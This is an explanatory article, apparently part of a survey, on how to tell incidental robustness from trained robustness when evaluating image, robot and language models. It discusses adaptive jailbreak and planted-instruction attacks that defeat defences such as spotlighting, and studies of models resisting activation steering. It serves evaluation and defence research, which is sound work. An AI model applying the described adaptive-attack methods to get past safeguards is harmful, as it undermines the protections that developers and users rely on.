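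It is also unclear how much the pretrained network contributes. *StarVLA-α* (2026) credits a strong vision-language network for its model's steady results under changes in language, lighting, background and layout. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead attributes differences in robustness to how that network's output reaches the part that chooses movements. Its model lost half a point under image noise but 78.8 points when the camera moved, falling to 9.8%. The older π0.5 model did best in that comparison, with 84.6% overall.

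The evidence for control is thinner than for images and text. Most of these experiments ran only in simulation, often with very simple robots, and the hardware tests used one type of robot. None of them compares diverse data with targeted randomization with the amount of training held equal. The fine-tuning by Fei and colleagues, for example, added both demonstrations and variety. The alterations in LIBERO-Plus aren't chosen to make a particular model fail, so a high score is weak evidence that a robot would withstand a learned attack like the one that toppled ANYmal.

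## How to tell incidental from trained robustness in an evaluation

A robustness score does not show where the robustness came from or how far it generalizes, so each question needs its own test. A chatbot that resists 99% of a fixed set of attacks may have learned to do so in safety training, or the attacks may be too weak to fool any recent model. Either way, the score does not show how the chatbot would fare against other attacks.

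### Removing the robustness training

The most direct test of origin is the counterfactual one, which compares two models that differ only in the robustness training.

Unless an evaluation also tests the model without the defence, a useless defence can look good. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of defences against planted instructions, ran a fixed attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. The attack succeeded 0.3% of the time, so even a defence that did nothing would have scored well against it. This baseline doesn't show whether the model's resistance came from Anthropic's safety training, because outsiders can't train a version without that training for comparison.

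The comparison also gives little evidence of how far the robustness generalizes. If an engineer removes noise training and accuracy on noisy pictures falls, the training helped with noise, but it may not have helped with fog.

### Comparing models at equal ordinary accuracy

Often no matched pair of models is available, only models that differ in many ways. Comparing their effective robustness instead of raw accuracy then adjusts for differences in general accuracy, but it doesn't identify the cause of any remaining difference. For example, CLIP and some adversarially trained networks were both more accurate on certain natural shifts than expected from their standard accuracy, for very different reasons.

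The answer also depends on which test counts as ordinary, as CLIP's results on Flickr pictures showed. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) proposes using several ordinary tests that together cover the training data of all the models. With two such tests, A and B, the line becomes a plane:

$$h(\mathrm{acc}_2)\approx w_0+w_1\,h(\mathrm{acc}_A)+w_2\,h(\mathrm{acc}_B)$$

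Here $h$ is a rescaling such as the logit, and the weights $w$ are fitted to many models. Using several tests usually predicted accuracy under distribution shift better than using one, including for zero-shot CLIP.

### Holding out whole families of disturbance

To measure how far robustness generalizes, the evaluator needs disturbances that the training didn't cover. Leaving out only the exact test disturbance isn't enough. In experiments by Mintun and colleagues, training on shifted images helped against motion blur. A fair test of robustness to blur would therefore exclude from training every kind of blur and anything with a similar effect.

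The PIPETTE experiments suggest grouping attacks on language models by strategy rather than wording. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that adversarial training remained brittle when its examples covered too few strategies.

A model may score well on a held-out family because of its pretraining or architecture rather than its robustness training. Running the same test on a version without that training would show whether the training generalized to the new family.

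### Varying the severity

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added Gaussian noise to handwritten digits at ten levels, raising the standard deviation by 0.08 per level on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. They trained networks on clean digits and level 1 only, with ordinary training and with more than 20 methods meant to improve generalization. For each method, the table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the three models that did best at level 4.

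| Network | Training | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Small convolutional | Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Spectral decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |

On the small network, CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4 but more than ten points behind at level 6. On ResNet-50, spectral decoupling and ordinary training nearly tied at level 4 but were 22 points apart at level 6. Some decline is unavoidable because noise destroys information, so the changes in ranking are more informative than the drops in score. Picking the models by their level 4 scores probably makes the drops look larger too. Bigger networks narrowed the differences under strong noise but didn't remove them.

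Robustness to a strong shift doesn't guarantee robustness to a mild one. Li and colleagues found that training on strongly shifted data sometimes protected against every milder shift, but sometimes barely helped or even did harm. They also found that, under a mild shift that was rare in pretraining, CLIP models adapted to new tasks could lose disproportionately more accuracy than models trained from scratch.

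### Repeating and rewording the question

A model can also fail when nothing has become harder. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to variant $j$, the family's score is

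$$R=\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

$R$ estimates the chance that four tries at each of the four variants would all be correct. If a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers, its accuracy on a single try is 96%, but $R$ is 5/15, or 33%.

The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on $R$. If every answer had the same independent 3% chance of being wrong, $R$ would be about 60%, so the mistakes must cluster. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions where its answers varied. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 models failed on the same variant, while models made few mistakes on the other three.

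Models that differ little on a single try can differ much more in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on $R$. Likewise, two versions of a model, one trained for robustness and one not, could look almost equal until someone repeats the test.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so the 86% doesn't describe easy questions in general. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

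### Letting the attacker adapt

Tests that use only fixed attacks can rank defences wrongly. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compared two defences on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 300 harmful requests. One reminds the model of its safety obligations, and the other, called spotlighting, tells it to treat part of the prompt as data. Fixed attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the reminder and 7.0% against spotlighting, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the attacker could adapt, the rates rose to 16.3% for the reminder and 31.3% for spotlighting, so a developer relying on the fixed test could easily have chosen spotlighting, the weaker defence.

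*The Attacker Moves Second* examined 12 defences for language models, and none held against strong adaptive attacks. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attack had never succeeded. Automated adaptive attacks aren't always stronger than fixed ones, and *AutoDojo*'s did worse in a few cases, mostly against defences that were already weak. It makes sense to run both and report the higher success rate, along with the compute spent, since success usually rises with compute.

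A failed attack may also reflect gradient masking. Croce and colleagues use a version of AutoAttack that flags results that may be unreliable, and they then try adaptive attacks. Attacks give an upper bound on robustness. Certified methods add a lower bound by proving that no permitted change can alter the answer, but this bound is often far too low. Neither bound shows whether the robustness was incidental or trained.

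### Checking the training data

If the training data already contained the test disturbance, a good score doesn't show that the model's robustness generalizes. The simplest check is to search the data. *LAION-C* searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar images.

Another check is to fine-tune a model on the exact disturbance and see how well it scores after that exposure. For pictures cut into bent vertical strips, fine-tuning raised one model's accuracy from 51.2% to 93.6%. If another model scored about 93% without such fine-tuning, it would be worth checking its training data for similar pictures. The score alone wouldn't prove exposure, because the model might generalize better.

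Filtering the data and retraining, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with renditions, gives stronger evidence, but few outsiders can afford to do it at scale. It still doesn't settle whether the robustness was incidental, because that depends on why someone included the renditions in the data.

### Correlating robustness with general capability

When nobody can retrain the models, a pattern across many of them can still give a clue. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. They put the models' scores on several capability benchmarks in a matrix $B$, with one row per model, and rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1. They then computed

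$$u=Bv,\qquad r=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

The vector $v$ is the first principal component, the direction in which the models' scores vary most, and $u$ holds each model's capability score. The Spearman correlation $r$ compares the ranking of the $m$ models by capability with their ranking on the safety benchmark. If there are no ties, $r$ has the form shown, where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks.

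The table gives invented scores for five models. With two positively correlated capability benchmarks, $v$ weights both equally, so $u$ is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by $\sqrt2$.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Misspelled questions answered | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | −1.91 | 55 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 52 | −1.23 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 66 | 0.54 | 72 | 90 |
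| D | 60 | 62 | 0.68 | 70 | 55 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 1.91 | 81 | 60 |

On misspelled questions, only C and D swap places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and $r$ is 0.9. For jailbreaks, they add up to 22 and $r$ is −0.1. In this example, robustness to misspelling seems to come with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks doesn't.

Ren and colleagues found a similar contrast in real chat models. The correlation between capability and robustness was 0.82 for ANLI, a set of reasoning questions chosen because older models got them wrong, and between −0.28 and −0.43 for three kinds of jailbreak. For image classifiers, with ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability, it was 0.98 for ImageNet-A and −0.42 for a gradient-based attack. All the classifiers in that comparison had adversarial training, so the negative correlation shows that the more accurate of them tended to be less robust,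 but it doesn't show whether the same is true of ordinary networks.

A high correlation doesn't prove that capability produced the robustness, because developers may give their strongest models more safety training. Suppose extra refusal training raised the jailbreak scores of D and E to 92 and 95. The correlation would rise from −0.1 to 0.9 with no change in their capability. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as developers adopt new training methods. A low correlation is also ambiguous, because training, architecture or a noisy test can produce it.

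A correlation between safety and capability can be misleading when it comes from only a few models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recognized harmless records of agents' behaviour as harmless. The correlation between this rate and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.85 across their first nine models and 0.16 across 20. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety between developers. Differences in training could explain that, but the study can't establish the cause.

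Results also depend on the choice of safety benchmark. In that study, AgentHarm counted a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and its best score went to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one of the least capable of the 18 models compared. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks, taken by 134 models, measured three separate abilities. Models that did well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalizes refusing harmless ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that benchmarks for the same capability rank models consistently, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often don't. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests agents' tendency to act unsafely, found a correlation of 0.10 between general capability and safety. Given the differences between safety benchmarks, that correlation may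 not hold for jailbreaks or planted instructions.

### A worked case: resistance to activation steering

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to its internal activations at every token. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied both incidental and trained resistance to steering. They steered models toward topics unrelated to the user's question, mostly using vectors from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, many of which people can interpret.

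In one example, the question was how to calculate probability and the steering pushed toward body positions. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, began writing about standing and sitting, announced that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant answer. The steering stayed on throughout. A separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each attempt from 0 to 100 and counted a new attempt only after an explicit restart. McKenzie and colleagues split the recovery rate into two parts:

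$$\text{recovery rate}=\text{share of responses with a restart}\times\text{share of restarts that improve the answer}$$

Under steering, Llama 3.3 restarted in 7.4% of responses, and about half of those restarts improved the answer, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. Four smaller models stayed below 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 responses. McKenzie and colleagues say Llama 3.3 was not trained to correct itself, which makes its resistance incidental, but they couldn't retrain it to find out which part of training was responsible.

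To test trained robustness, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on invented answers that go off topic, admit it and start again. They trained only on the text from the admission onward, so the model wouldn't learn to go off topic. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The recovery rate still rose because there were more restarts, so that figure alone would have suggested that the model had become better at recovering. The researchers tested only one training method, and they didn't steer the model during training. Doing so might have taught it to recover more effectively.

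Off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so a restart doesn't by itself show that the model detects tampering with its activations. In a prefilling test, an unsteered Llama 3.3 continued steered, off-topic answers from their first 500 to 2,000 characters. It restarted 7.0 to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering, so steering makes recovery harder.

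A related control tested why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 with no prior text, 30.4 after a relevant passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Relevant text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the correction being more helpful text than the relevant passage, or from some internal process that it sets off and that resists the steering.

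**Ablation.** McKenzie and colleagues also switched off 26 internal features that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. The recovery rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. When they switched off random features with similar activity instead, the rate was 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original, so the drop wasn't a general effect of damaging the model. On 20 new questions, the rate fell from 5.0% to between 2.9% and 3.8%, depending on which of the features they switched off, a difference of only three to five responses out of about 240. Ablation identifies parts of the finished network that contribute to recovery. It can't show whether the resistance was incidental or trained, because removing a feature doesn't undo the training that produced it.

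The other tests partly show how far the robustness generalizes. Steering with vectors made from Wikipedia articles instead of autoencoder features gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%. Recovery peaked at a moderate steering strength, and stronger steering reduced the output to repetition. All the steering added a vector at a single layer, and nobody searched for vectors that would prevent recovery, so resistance to an adaptive attacker is unknown.

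We can't tell whether model size explains the difference between Llama 3.3 and the smaller models, because the five models come from two families and also differ in architecture and training. The team also steered the models at different depths, about 41% of the way through the layers in Llama 3.3 and about 59% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and chose the Llama 3.3 layer partly because it gave clearer results. Smaller models might also return to the topic without announcing it, which the scoring would miss. Size also confounds the comparison between incidental and trained resistance, because the incidental resistance comes from a 70-billion-parameter model and the trained resistance from an 8-billion-parameter one. Separating these causes would take several sizes of one architecture with the same pretraining, each trained with and without the self-correction examples.
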